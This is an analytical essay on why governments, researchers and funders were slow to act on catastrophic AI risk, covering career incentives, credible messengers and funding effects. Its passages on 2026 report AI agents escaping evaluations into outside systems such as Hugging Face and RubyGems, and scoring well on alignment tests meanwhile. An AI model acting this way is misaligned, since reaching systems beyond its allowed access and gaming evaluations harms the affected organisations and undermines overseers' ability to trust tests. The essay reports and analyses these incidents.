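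The usual reply is that extending a mandate takes staff, a budget and a powerful sponsor, and that a sentence in a strategy document provides none of them. Britain's 2018 plan for biological threats ran to 48 pages, one of which covered how to carry it out. A witness told the Lords committee that "very little" of it had happened by the time COVID-19 appeared. The officials who coordinated risk planning could press departments to prepare, but they couldn't compel them or formally audit their plans. The ministerial subcommittee that dealt with such threats had stopped meeting in July 2019. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, doubted that even a minister for resilience would help, because no such minister could persuade the Chancellor to pay for "something that is not happening".

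This reply works well for a civil servant with no money and a full list of other duties, but less well for a prime minister or president, who can supply all three things and for most of the period chose not to. In their case, "it was nobody's job" describes their own decision, which they perhaps made because the evidence seemed weak.

### The UK AI Safety Institute as a test

If narrow mandates were the main obstacle, bodies with broad ones should have responded first, and to a limited extent they did. The Lords committee on extreme risks heard evidence about AI nearly two years before ChatGPT, and Congress ordered its assessment before most politicians had discussed the subject. But this early attention didn't lead to early action, and the United Nations, whose mandate is even broader, responded no earlier than national governments.

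Creating an office responsible for AI risk should also speed up the response, which is the reasoning behind a proposed select committee on AI in Congress. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) makes a similar point by comparing loss of control, which has a few underfunded institutes, with climate change, which has a permanent scientific panel, a treaty and large budgets. Chatonsky, who invests in AI companies, wants a permanent panel for AI too. Climate policy is only a partly encouraging precedent, however. Britain has had an independent climate committee since 2008, and in 2021 the committee found that the country was failing to adapt quickly enough, despite having the resources.

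Britain's AI Safety Institute is the best available test of this explanation. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. The House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that the taskforce's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, was giving evidence to Parliament by 12 September. In November Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The government had declined to create a resilience office in January, but before the end of the year it had a standing body for AI, with staff and money.

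The institute can't have caused this impressive speed, because it did not exist yet. The main cause was Sunak's backing, in a year when ChatGPT and the open letters had already put the subject on the agenda. This looks much more like one of Kingdon's policy windows than the effect of a new mandate.

Sunak lost office in July 2024, but the next government kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute also published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that more than 30 nations supported, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. However, the institute is a research body and has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

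The answers to two parliamentary questions from 20 February 2026 suggest how far the institute's influence reached within government. One question asked the Cabinet Office, which produces the risk register, whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government already listed AI as a chronic risk, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The other asked the science department, which houses the institute, about the risks of advanced AI. Its minister said that the government was preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative impacts on society and national security", according to Parallel Parliament. The questions were not identical, and written answers commit the government to little. Still, the science department discussed what advanced AI might do, while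 the Cabinet Office, which has no comparable institute, referred to its existing list of risks.

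## The case that interest in it hurt careers

Giving someone responsibility for AI risk achieves little if they are embarrassed to bring it up. For much of the time since 2000, taking the subject seriously could make researchers look eccentric and officials look foolish. If enough people kept their worries to themselves for that reason, institutions heard less concern than existed and may have found the silence reassuring.

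### Three people with reasons to keep quiet

Universities grant tenure, a permanent post, after several years of probation. To earn it, a researcher has to publish in well-ranked journals before a deadline, and other specialists decide which papers get in. In 2005 a paper about losing control of superintelligence would have had no experiment to report and few qualified reviewers. Even without ridicule, writing it would have taken her months and done little for her job prospects. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) describes the general problem, in which a junior researcher may avoid a topic she thinks important because she expects colleagues not to value it and reviewers to reject it.

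A civil servant needs ministers to trust her judgement. If she warns that AI could kill everyone and nothing happens, they may take her other advice less seriously. If she leaves the warning out and disaster follows, nearly everyone else will have left it out too. She can compromise by mentioning the danger briefly and late. The British AI strategy of 2021 did discuss existential risk, but in three paragraphs on the last page of a 62-page document, as Spiked (2023) pointed out. (The officials who wrote it may simply have thought that three paragraphs were enough.)

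A politician can believe warnings about catastrophic AI risk and still see no advantage in repeating them, because voters notice a law's burdens but not the catastrophe it prevents. *What Washington Says About AGI* reviewed the public statements of every member of Congress and found few members who took artificial general intelligence seriously, with no clear split by ideology. The result is rough because language models did the searching and scoring, and public statements don't show what the other members thought privately.

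None of these people has to lie. Each can just talk about something else.

### How silence misleads people

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold an opinion but wrongly think the others don't share it. In the classic study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) examined drinking at Princeton. As *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises it, students said they were less comfortable with campus drinking habits than they believed other students were. This misjudgement was associated with doing less about the problem and feeling more alienated.

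In a hypothetical laboratory of ten researchers, seven privately think AI could be catastrophic, but nobody wants to be the first to say so. One of the seven would speak up after hearing one colleague do it, and five others would need to hear two, three, four, five and six colleagues respectively. The last, an older man, would need to hear three. All seven stay silent because each is waiting for at least one colleague to speak first.

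A government adviser visits the laboratory thinking there is a 50% chance that the danger is serious. She assumes that each researcher has a 30% chance of mentioning it if it is serious, and a 5% chance if it isn't. All ten say nothing. On her assumptions, the probability of that is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, if the danger is serious, and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, if it isn't. Her estimate therefore falls from 50% to 0.028 ÷ (0.028 + 0.599), or about 4.5%. Her arithmetic is correct, but these researchers would have kept quiet in either case, so their silence was not evidence either way and she should have stayed at 50%.

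Then the older man retires, stops caring what his colleagues think, and speaks. The researcher who needed to hear one person now speaks too, followed by the one who needed to hear two, and so on until all seven have said what they think, though nobody's private opinion has changed. But if the researcher who needed to hear one colleague had needed two, the retired man would have been the only one to speak, and the adviser might have taken him for a crank. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described such chains in 1978 and stressed how much can depend on one person's threshold.

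AI agents can misjudge group opinion in the same way. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes a simulation in which 80% of each group privately opposed a policy. After a discussion in which most agents went along with the policy, those who opposed it estimated that only 42% to 66% of the group shared their view, depending on the model. The model that conformed most also underestimated the opposition most. Because language models aren't people, this is better evidence that the mechanism is possible than that it operated in established institutions.

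Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 looks rather like the retirement in the example. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as writing that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed him, and senators were responding within about 48 hours. According to Fortune (2026), none of four earlier episodes had produced a similar political response. Granovetter's model can explain both the earlier failures and this success because tiny differences matter so much in it, but that also makes the model hard to disprove.

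Another difficulty with the comparison is that specialists had hardly been hiding the subject from one another. The heads of leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction in 2023. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely debate and calculate the risk. So in 2026 it was mainly the public that had been mistaken about what researchers thought.

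### What people say about their own experience

The clearest first-hand account is Huw Price's *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022). Price recalls planning the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in the spring of 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy software engineer who had helped to build Skype. Price remarked that people regarded some of the subjects they wanted to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project mattered, since serious risks might be going unexamined because of their poor reputation. The founders decided to use the good reputations of Cambridge and their supporters to make the subjects more respectable.

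Price calls the problem a reputation trap. Outsiders avoid a subject to protect their reputations, and they ignore even good evidence from people who work on it, because those people have already lost theirs. His main example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can happen at around room temperature. The example is awkward because Price had bet on two cold fusion projects, and in 2019 three physicists judged that neither had shown convincing evidence. Price accepts that most fringe ideas turn out to be wrong. Ridicule usually gets rid of bad ideas quickly, but it can do great harm when the dismissed idea is a warning about a catastrophe.

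David Krueger, a machine-learning professor in Montreal, told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that for most of his time in the field extinction was "a taboo topic, and researchers feared for their careers". He encountered the taboo himself, but he was describing other researchers' fear, and he didn't say how many felt it. He also said that he had talked about the risk at every chance for over a decade, and he still became a professor.

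Another part of Krueger's testimony counts against the idea that many researchers were worried but silent. When he went to Montreal to study AI, he hoped the experts would have good reasons not to be concerned about extinction, but he found that "nobody was really thinking about it". A taboo can stop people from thinking about a subject as well as from discussing it, so both of his statements may be true. But if most researchers had no worries to hide, one person speaking out could not have led them to voice any.

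Several sources document the association of AI risk with science fiction. Müller and Bostrom (2016) say in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that they surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 partly because some people ignored the risks or "considered [them] science fiction". In 2009 a panel of the main association of AI researchers said it was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* quotes the panel and lists insults that critics had used, including "technopanic", "Terminator-like fantasies" and "nerd Apocalypse".

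AI researchers had a further reason to avoid grand predictions. Funders had cut back sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after AI failed to live up to its promises. In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 30% of respondents still thought that funding and jobs in their field would fall by at least half within ten years. Yampolskiy reports that a paper on deliberately malicious AI led some senior researchers to contact its authors, concerned that such work might hurt funding for AI research. This is the closest thing to a direct warning in Yampolskiy's account, and the senior researchers seem to have worried more about the whole field's funding than about anyone's dignity.

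Officials have left much less testimony. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) recounts that in spring 2023 a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether it was "crazy" to worry that everyone on Earth would die because of AI, and she couldn't help laughing. Anyone in government who was privately worried could have concluded that saying so would invite ridicule, but the incident doesn't show that any official kept quiet for that reason. It also didn't keep the subject out of the White House for long, since the heads of leading AI companies went there in May to discuss AI's risks.

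### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

If pluralistic ignorance was keeping AI researchers quiet, they should have underestimated how many of their colleagues were worried. Michael and colleagues tested this in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release. They asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, what they thought and how many of their colleagues they expected to agree.

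| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| General AI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for the field | 58% | 56% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Automation through AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
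| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |

More than a third of the researchers thought a disaster on the scale of nuclear war was plausible, and as a group they were almost exactly right about how many of their colleagues thought so. The method can detect misjudgments of colleagues' views, since the same researchers were badly wrong on several other questions.

This is strong evidence against pluralistic ignorance in that field by 2022, but the results cover 327 people, about 5% of those eligible, and most worked in the United States. An accurate average can also hide many individual guesses that were too high or too low. The survey isn't evidence about 2005 or 2015, when far fewer people discussed the subject. And a junior researcher who knows that a third of her colleagues share her concern may still worry that the other two thirds will review her papers.

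### Careers built on the subject

Some people did well out of studying catastrophic AI risk. Oxford and Cambridge both had research centres for it, and by 2026 AI companies employed safety teams. Nuclear weapons offer a precedent. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, reviews a history in which Benjamin Wilson of Harvard argues that Cold War experts at universities and think tanks gained power and money by advising the US government on nuclear arms.

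By the end of 2023 some critics thought the pressure had reversed. Spiked's columnist claimed that mocking "Terminator AI hysteria" could now damage a career. The columnist was guessing at other people's fears, as advocates of the opposite view often do. But the incentives did depend on the date and the employer. For example, a post at the Oxford centre in 2010 didn't help someone who wanted a job in an ordinary computer science department.

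Tenure is a bigger problem for the career explanation. Tenured professors are very hard to dismiss, so thousands of academics could have spoken about catastrophic AI risk without fear of losing their jobs, but few did. Tenured professors still want grants, good students and the respect of their peers, and most have spent a decade on another subject by the time they get tenure. But the simplest explanation for why most of them stayed quiet is that they had not thought much about the argument or did not believe it.

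### Why motives don't settle the argument

Yampolskiy applies the career explanation to the sceptics, arguing that people whose salary, funding and share options depend on building AI find it hard to accept that AI may be unsafe. He compares the industry to tobacco and oil companies that denied the harm their products did.

The conflict of interest is a good reason not to let companies certify their own products, but it doesn't show that the sceptics are wrong. Medical studies had established the dangers of smoking, so nobody had to infer them from the motives of tobacco executives. There are no equivalent studies of superintelligence, and Yampolskiy accepts that the evidence about future systems is weaker because nobody can test them yet.

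Yann LeCun, who spent years running AI research at Meta, had an obvious interest in AI's success. As Koçak and colleagues describe his argument, people will have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Those claims may well be wrong, but testing them requires examining whether defences keep up with attacks and how fast discoveries spread. LeCun's salary is not evidence on either question. The same charge of self-interest could be made against Yampolskiy, whose own career rests on the claim that advanced AI is dangerous. Yampolskiy also answers many of the sceptics' arguments directly, and those replies are worth more than the charge of self-interest.

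### Who spoke first

If careers were the main obstacle, the first people to speak should have been those with little to lose, such as the retired, the tenured and the rich. Many of the first to speak did fit that description. Bill Joy had already co-founded Sun Microsystems. Rees and Price were eminent Cambridge professors when they planned their centre, and Tallinn had his own money. Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark were established professors in 2014, and Geoffrey Hinton was 75 when he left Google in 2023 and began to speak freely. Eliezer Yudkowsky was neither rich nor eminent in 2000, but he had no academic career to damage.

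Some of the early speakers were not senior. Bostrom was at the start of his career when he published his 2002 paper, and Krueger was a student when he began arguing with his colleagues. The list of early speakers is also biased, because newspapers are more likely to quote Stephen Hawking than a doctoral student. It would contain mostly famous names even if junior and senior people had spoken equally often.

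Members of the House of Lords have job security because they don't face elections, and their committee on extreme risks took up AI before ChatGPT existed. But Rees sat on that committee, so his expertise may explain its interest just as well as job security does. Senator Bernie Sanders does face elections, and Common Dreams describes him as one of the few members of Congress to warn consistently about AI's effects on society.

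The career explanation also implies that people were more worried in private than they said in public. Coxon's account supports this for senior staff at AI companies in 2026. The best evidence for the earlier years is from 2016, when the median researcher in the survey of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, while the Stanford panel publicly offered reassurance. The two are compatible, since a researcher can think a disaster is possible one day without thinking it is imminent. But an official who read only the panel's report would not have learned what the typical researcher in the survey thought.

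## The case that institutions waited for trusted messengers

Most officials who hear that people could lose control of AI can't check the claim themselves. They would need to follow technical research on how AI systems acquire goals, and the specialists who do follow it disagree. But officials can look at who is giving the warning and decide whether to believe them. So the delay may have lasted until people they trusted gave the warning in a way that was hard to dismiss.

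### Judging the speaker

The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Someone who can't assess an expert's argument can still check the expert's qualifications, what the expert stands to gain, and how many other experts agree. These checks are sensible, but they didn't give officials a clear answer about AI.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun thinks the risk is close to zero, so a minister who trusted Turing Award winners would still have to decide which of them to believe.

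Independence was a problem because the people who know most about frontier models usually work for the companies that sell them. A university professor has less to gain but probably hasn't seen the models that companies are still testing.

Agreement among experts counts for much less if they didn't reach their opinions independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. If 1,000 people sign a letter about AI and 990 of them do so because they trust the other ten, an official who reads it learns roughly what ten people think. The list of names doesn't show which signatories examined the problem themselves.

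Some legislators would rather leave the judgment about AI to colleagues. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat, the party's senior member on a committee, who supported a special committee on AI. The lawmaker thought it would be a "waste" to have their own staff learn about AI in depth when the new panel could "do that work for me". This is a reasonable way to divide up work, but most members would then be relying on colleagues who are themselves deciding whom to trust.

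### Why a costly warning is easier to believe

A costly signal is a statement that people believe because making it requires the speaker to give up something a dishonest speaker would not. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which explained why employers might value a degree that taught nothing useful, as long as less able workers found it harder to earn.

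Suppose an engineer who works for a dam's owner warns the town below that the dam may burst. The town council has no engineers of its own. If speaking out costs nothing, an honest engineer might do it, but so might a dishonest one who made up the story to sell it to a newspaper for $20,000. Now suppose anyone who speaks out loses a $50,000 bonus. The dishonest engineer would end up $30,000 worse off by speaking, so he keeps quiet. The honest one speaks if protecting the town is worth more than $50,000 to her, so the council can be fairly sure an engineer who speaks out means what she says.

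She could still be wrong about the dam. If only half of the engineers who sincerely fear a collapse are right, her lost bonus can't justify putting the danger above 50%. An equally worried engineer with large debts may also decide that she can't afford to speak up, so an institution that waits for costly warnings will miss some real dangers.

### Three surges of attention

Public attention to catastrophic AI risk rose sharply in 2014–15, in 2023 and in September 2026. Official responses came much sooner after each successive rise, although the dates alone don't show that the warnings caused them.

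| Warning | Official responses |
|---|---|
| Open letter on AI research, January 2015 | White House report on AI after 21 months |
| Open letter calling for a pause, 22 March 2023 | British money for an AI taskforce after 33 days; White House meeting with company heads after 43 days |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, 8 September 2026 | A senator's inquiry into OpenAI after 1 day; a Senate hearing after 22 days |

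The best-known people warning about AI in 2014 were not AI researchers. Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "we are summoning the demon". Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, had the expertise they lacked. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015 brought in many more AI researchers, but its language was mild. The signatories asked for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and didn't mention extinction. Musk gave $10 million for this research, a large gift for such a small field, though a small part of his fortune. Officials noticed the concern, but the White House report of 2016 concluded that it should have little effect on policy.

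In 2023 the warnings came from people who had invented the technology or were selling it. Thousands signed the pause letter in March. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed it, says in AIM's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* that he never expected a pause and wanted to get the risk onto the public agenda. On 1 May Hinton announced that he had left Google and could speak freely. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May, with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among its signatories.

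Britain announced its AI taskforce a week before Hinton's announcement, and the White House meeting took place before the extinction statement. The pause letter came early enough to have prompted both the taskforce and the meeting, but so did GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days before the letter.

The attention didn't last. Wilson complained on a forum for effective altruists that existential risk had mostly dropped out of the major media within a couple of years. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023, the press covered it mainly as a fight over who would run the company. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the G7 group of wealthy democracies also gave safety more space in its documents for a time, then went back to emphasising prosperity.

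Hardly anyone had heard of Jacob Coxon before September 2026. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Current employees confirmed his account under their own names, which was new. One of them, Samuel Marks, said publicly that Anthropic's more senior people were generally more worried, according to Axios.

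Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Solender reported that congressional leaders showed little urgency and that the House planned to sit for only four more days before the November elections. The New York City Council moved faster. On 5 October it held a joint hearing of all its members, the first since 2022, on a package of AI bills. Coxon came voluntarily, and the council subpoenaed two other former insiders, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't tell the council how big the risk was.

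Fame and scientific standing don't explain the speed of these responses. Hawking was one of the best-known scientists in the world, but his warning led to much less official activity than Coxon's.

### What Coxon gave up

Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety after four months, and employees there own none of their promised shares until they have stayed six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Mills noted that other researchers had resigned over safety, but after years of work and presumably with their shares.

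Coxon's sacrifice was a weaker signal than it first appears, because he kept shares in OpenAI. They could gain value if his warning convinced investors that AI was extraordinarily powerful, though they would lose value if it led to strict regulation. Writing such a widely read post may also benefit him. But he said that he was leaving the industry, and an AI researcher who does that gives up a very high salary.

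Marks and his colleague Evan Hubinger gave up no shares, but they agreed with Coxon while their employer was preparing to sell stock to the public. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that the warning could complicate the sale. Marks and Hubinger's support probably did more for Coxon's credibility than the lost shares did, because he had made a claim about what his colleagues believed and they could confirm it.

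An earlier insider's warning, made at financial risk, had drawn nothing like the reaction of September 2026. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.) That was a bigger risk for him than a two-month wait would have been for Coxon. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) names Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever as others who had already warned from the inside.

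Coxon also differed from the usual whistleblower, who reveals something that investigators can check. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would come under pressure to do so. Stanciuc stresses that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate, not fake. Forlini (2026) complained that he left people frightened without telling them what to do. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but his warning was mostly a forecast, and sincere people often make bad forecasts.

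### Warnings that look like marketing

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that an executive who warns that AI could end humanity is also describing how powerful the company's product is. In December 1953, American tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to respond to evidence about smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have done the reverse by talking about huge future dangers, which makes discrimination and misinformation look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

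Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about what happened after the warnings. Musk and other executives signed the pause letter in March 2023, but none of them paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

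This shows that companies may have benefited from the warnings, but not that they gave them for that reason. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked. Some of his history is doubtful. He writes that US government documents from 2016 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI, but that year's White House report discussed human extinction. Bostrom's paper on existential risk also came out 13 years before OpenAI was founded.

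The suspicion still matters, because an official doesn't need to prove bad faith to discount a warning. Signing a one-sentence statement requires almost no sacrifice from a chief executive, so a cynical one could sign it as easily as a sincere one. Refusing to sell a product is better evidence of sincerity because the company gives up revenue. Developments Today's *From Mocking Safety Tests to Rebuilding Them* describes how Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model because criminals might exploit its hacking abilities, a decision that seemed to impress the White House. Soon afterwards Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president, said that an order requiring government tests might follow. The account is second-hand and concerns misuse rather than loss of control, and a sceptic could add that calling a model too dangerous to release is also good advertising.

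Even a disinterested speaker can lose credibility by making extreme predictions. The House Democrat who wanted a special committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and told Solender that people who bring such predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This reaction can be rational. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the danger is real, and a one in 20 chance that a researcher would warn her about it even if it weren't, through dishonesty or honest error. Even if a real danger were certain to produce a warning, she should think that a warning is about 50 times as likely to be false as true. Dishonesty is less likely if the researcher gives up money, but the lawmaker still has to allow for honest error.

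Yoshua Bengio answered the charge that AI companies' warnings are marketing in his speech to the UN Security Council in September 2026. He said that he understood the distrust, but that the recent dangerous behaviour of AI agents was "well documented and validated by many independent experts". In other words, people can look at what happened without having to trust the companies.

This is a good answer about the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into, compiled its own timeline of the attack and had no obvious reason to make another company's product look impressive. The UN's scientific panel on AI also examined the incident, although Bengio co-chairs that panel, so its findings aren't entirely independent of him. But confirming the break-in doesn't show that AI could kill everyone within a decade. In the same speech, Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent"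 but accepted that the future was uncertain and debated.

### The incidents of 2026

Coxon resigned at the end of a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly escaped from tests into other organisations' systems. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and carried out about 17,600 actions over five days, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a public software library. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during similar tests. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

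Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Kokotajlo told the New York councillors that OpenAI took days to find out, and that the agents had earned "reasonable-looking scores" on tests of whether they would behave as intended. If he is right, officials can't just rely on test results instead of people.

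*AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026) describes the incidents as a preview of what losing control of AI would look like. The incidents also make it hard to tell whether new evidence or new messengers moved Congress, because both arrived within a few weeks of each other. Reporters disagreed at the time. Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Coxon's warning "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Senators were already working on the bill she described, however. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) credits the incidents.

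Senator Josh Hawley seems to have responded to both. He wrote to Altman the day after Coxon's post and said that "new, disturbing evidence" about the Hugging Face attack had prompted his inquiry (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). But he also used the new extinction warnings to strengthen his case (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Bernie Sanders invited Hinton and Max Tegmark to a private Senate briefing on 16 September, along with Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026).

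September 2025 helps separate the two causes, because trusted people gave similar warnings then, before any of these incidents. More than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, former presidents and senior staff at AI companies, called for international "red lines" on AI. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, the call was unlikely to change policy much, largely because the US government was opposed. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records that Bengio also briefed the Security Council that month, but the council did not devote a meeting to AI safety until a year later. Many of the speakers were the same both times, so the incidents probably explain much of the difference in response.

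The full extent of the Hugging Face attack was public by mid-August, weeks before Coxon's post, but Congress did little about it until September. Members were on summer recess, so this isn't strong evidence that they were indifferent. Not everyone was waiting for Coxon, either. On 7 September, the day before he resigned, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that AI could pose an existential risk, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Most likely, the incidents made the warning believable and Coxon got people to pay attention to it.

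### Which messengers persuade people

The most direct evidence comes from focus groups that the consultancy Engagious held that summer. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and mid-August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to show which parts of a message they like.

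In July the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of the attack, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

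This suggests that a real event persuades sceptical people better than a famous executive does. But the experiment wasn't controlled, because Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, for example by adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Focus groups are also small. And Engagious didn't test someone like Coxon, who had left the industry and given up money, so the results count against company heads as messengers more than against messengers in general.

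There are few better experiments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, notes that there is little research on how people change their minds about this risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people, but they compared topics rather than speakers. They argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

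Politicians may not have needed a trusted messenger to win public support for safety rules. In the July round, Engagious found that participants backed all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

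## The case that funders and advocates kept others out

On this explanation, the people who warned about AI risk slowed other institutions down without meaning to. They also decided which researchers to fund and which politicians to approach. Other funders may have seen their grants and concluded that somebody was already dealing with AI risk, or that the subject belonged to effective altruists. For years, hardly any of them asked legislators for anything.

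### How one donor can displace others

Crowding out is a fall in one party's funding or effort that another party's funding or effort causes. Suppose a philanthropist adds an amount P to a field and other funders respond by withdrawing cP, where c measures how strongly they react. The field gains P − cP, or (1 − c)P. Money that others would have started giving, but now don't, counts as withdrawn. If P is $10 million, the results look like this:

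| c | What other funders do | Net gain to the field |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Add $3 million | $13 million |
| 0 | Nothing | $10 million |
| 0.7 | Withdraw $7 million | $3 million |
| 1.2 | Withdraw $12 million | −$2 million |

When c is below zero, the first grant attracts more money, which economists call crowding in. This can happen because donors take a grant as a sign that an organisation is good, according to *Government Expenditures and Philanthropic Donations* (2017). When c is between zero and one, the field still grows, but by less than the philanthropist spent. When c is above one, the field would have been better off if the philanthropist had kept the money. For that to happen, the philanthropist would have to put other donors off, perhaps by making the subject look partisan or odd, and not just lead them to think their help isn't needed.

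Even a c of 0.7 could explain part of the delay. AI safety would have had more money overall but from fewer kinds of funder, and a ministry that left the subject to a foundation would not itself have responded to the risk.

Economists have mostly studied a related case, in which government grants to charities displace private gifts. Using data on more than 8,000 charities, Andreoni and Payne estimated in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* that each dollar of grants reduced private gifts by about 72 cents. This was mostly because the charities that received grants put less work into raising money, not because donors lost interest. If the same thing happened in AI safety, a think tank with a five-year grant would have had little reason to visit other foundations and explain the subject to them.

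Other studies reach different conclusions. Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2013), in *Do Grants to Charities Crowd Out Other Income?*, compared British charities that won lottery grants with charities that applied and failed. Overall, they found no crowding out, and the benefits were greater for small charities and possibly for new projects. *Government support and charitable donations* found that about two-thirds of earlier estimates pointed to crowding out, while IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* finds little evidence for it. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, reviewed four theories and concluded that none could explain such varied results.

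Crowding out is hard to measure partly because a good cause can attract public and private money at the same time. After an earthquake, governments and private donors both give more, which looks like crowding in even if each public grant displaces some private gifts. An early study by Payne that allowed for this bias put c, the private giving displaced per dollar of government grants, at about 0.5, according to NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*

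AI safety in 2015 was more like the small charities in the lottery study than like a typical American charity, so crowding in is the better guess. But these economists did not study whether one private foundation can deter governments and other foundations.

### The grants to Georgetown, RAND and congressional fellows

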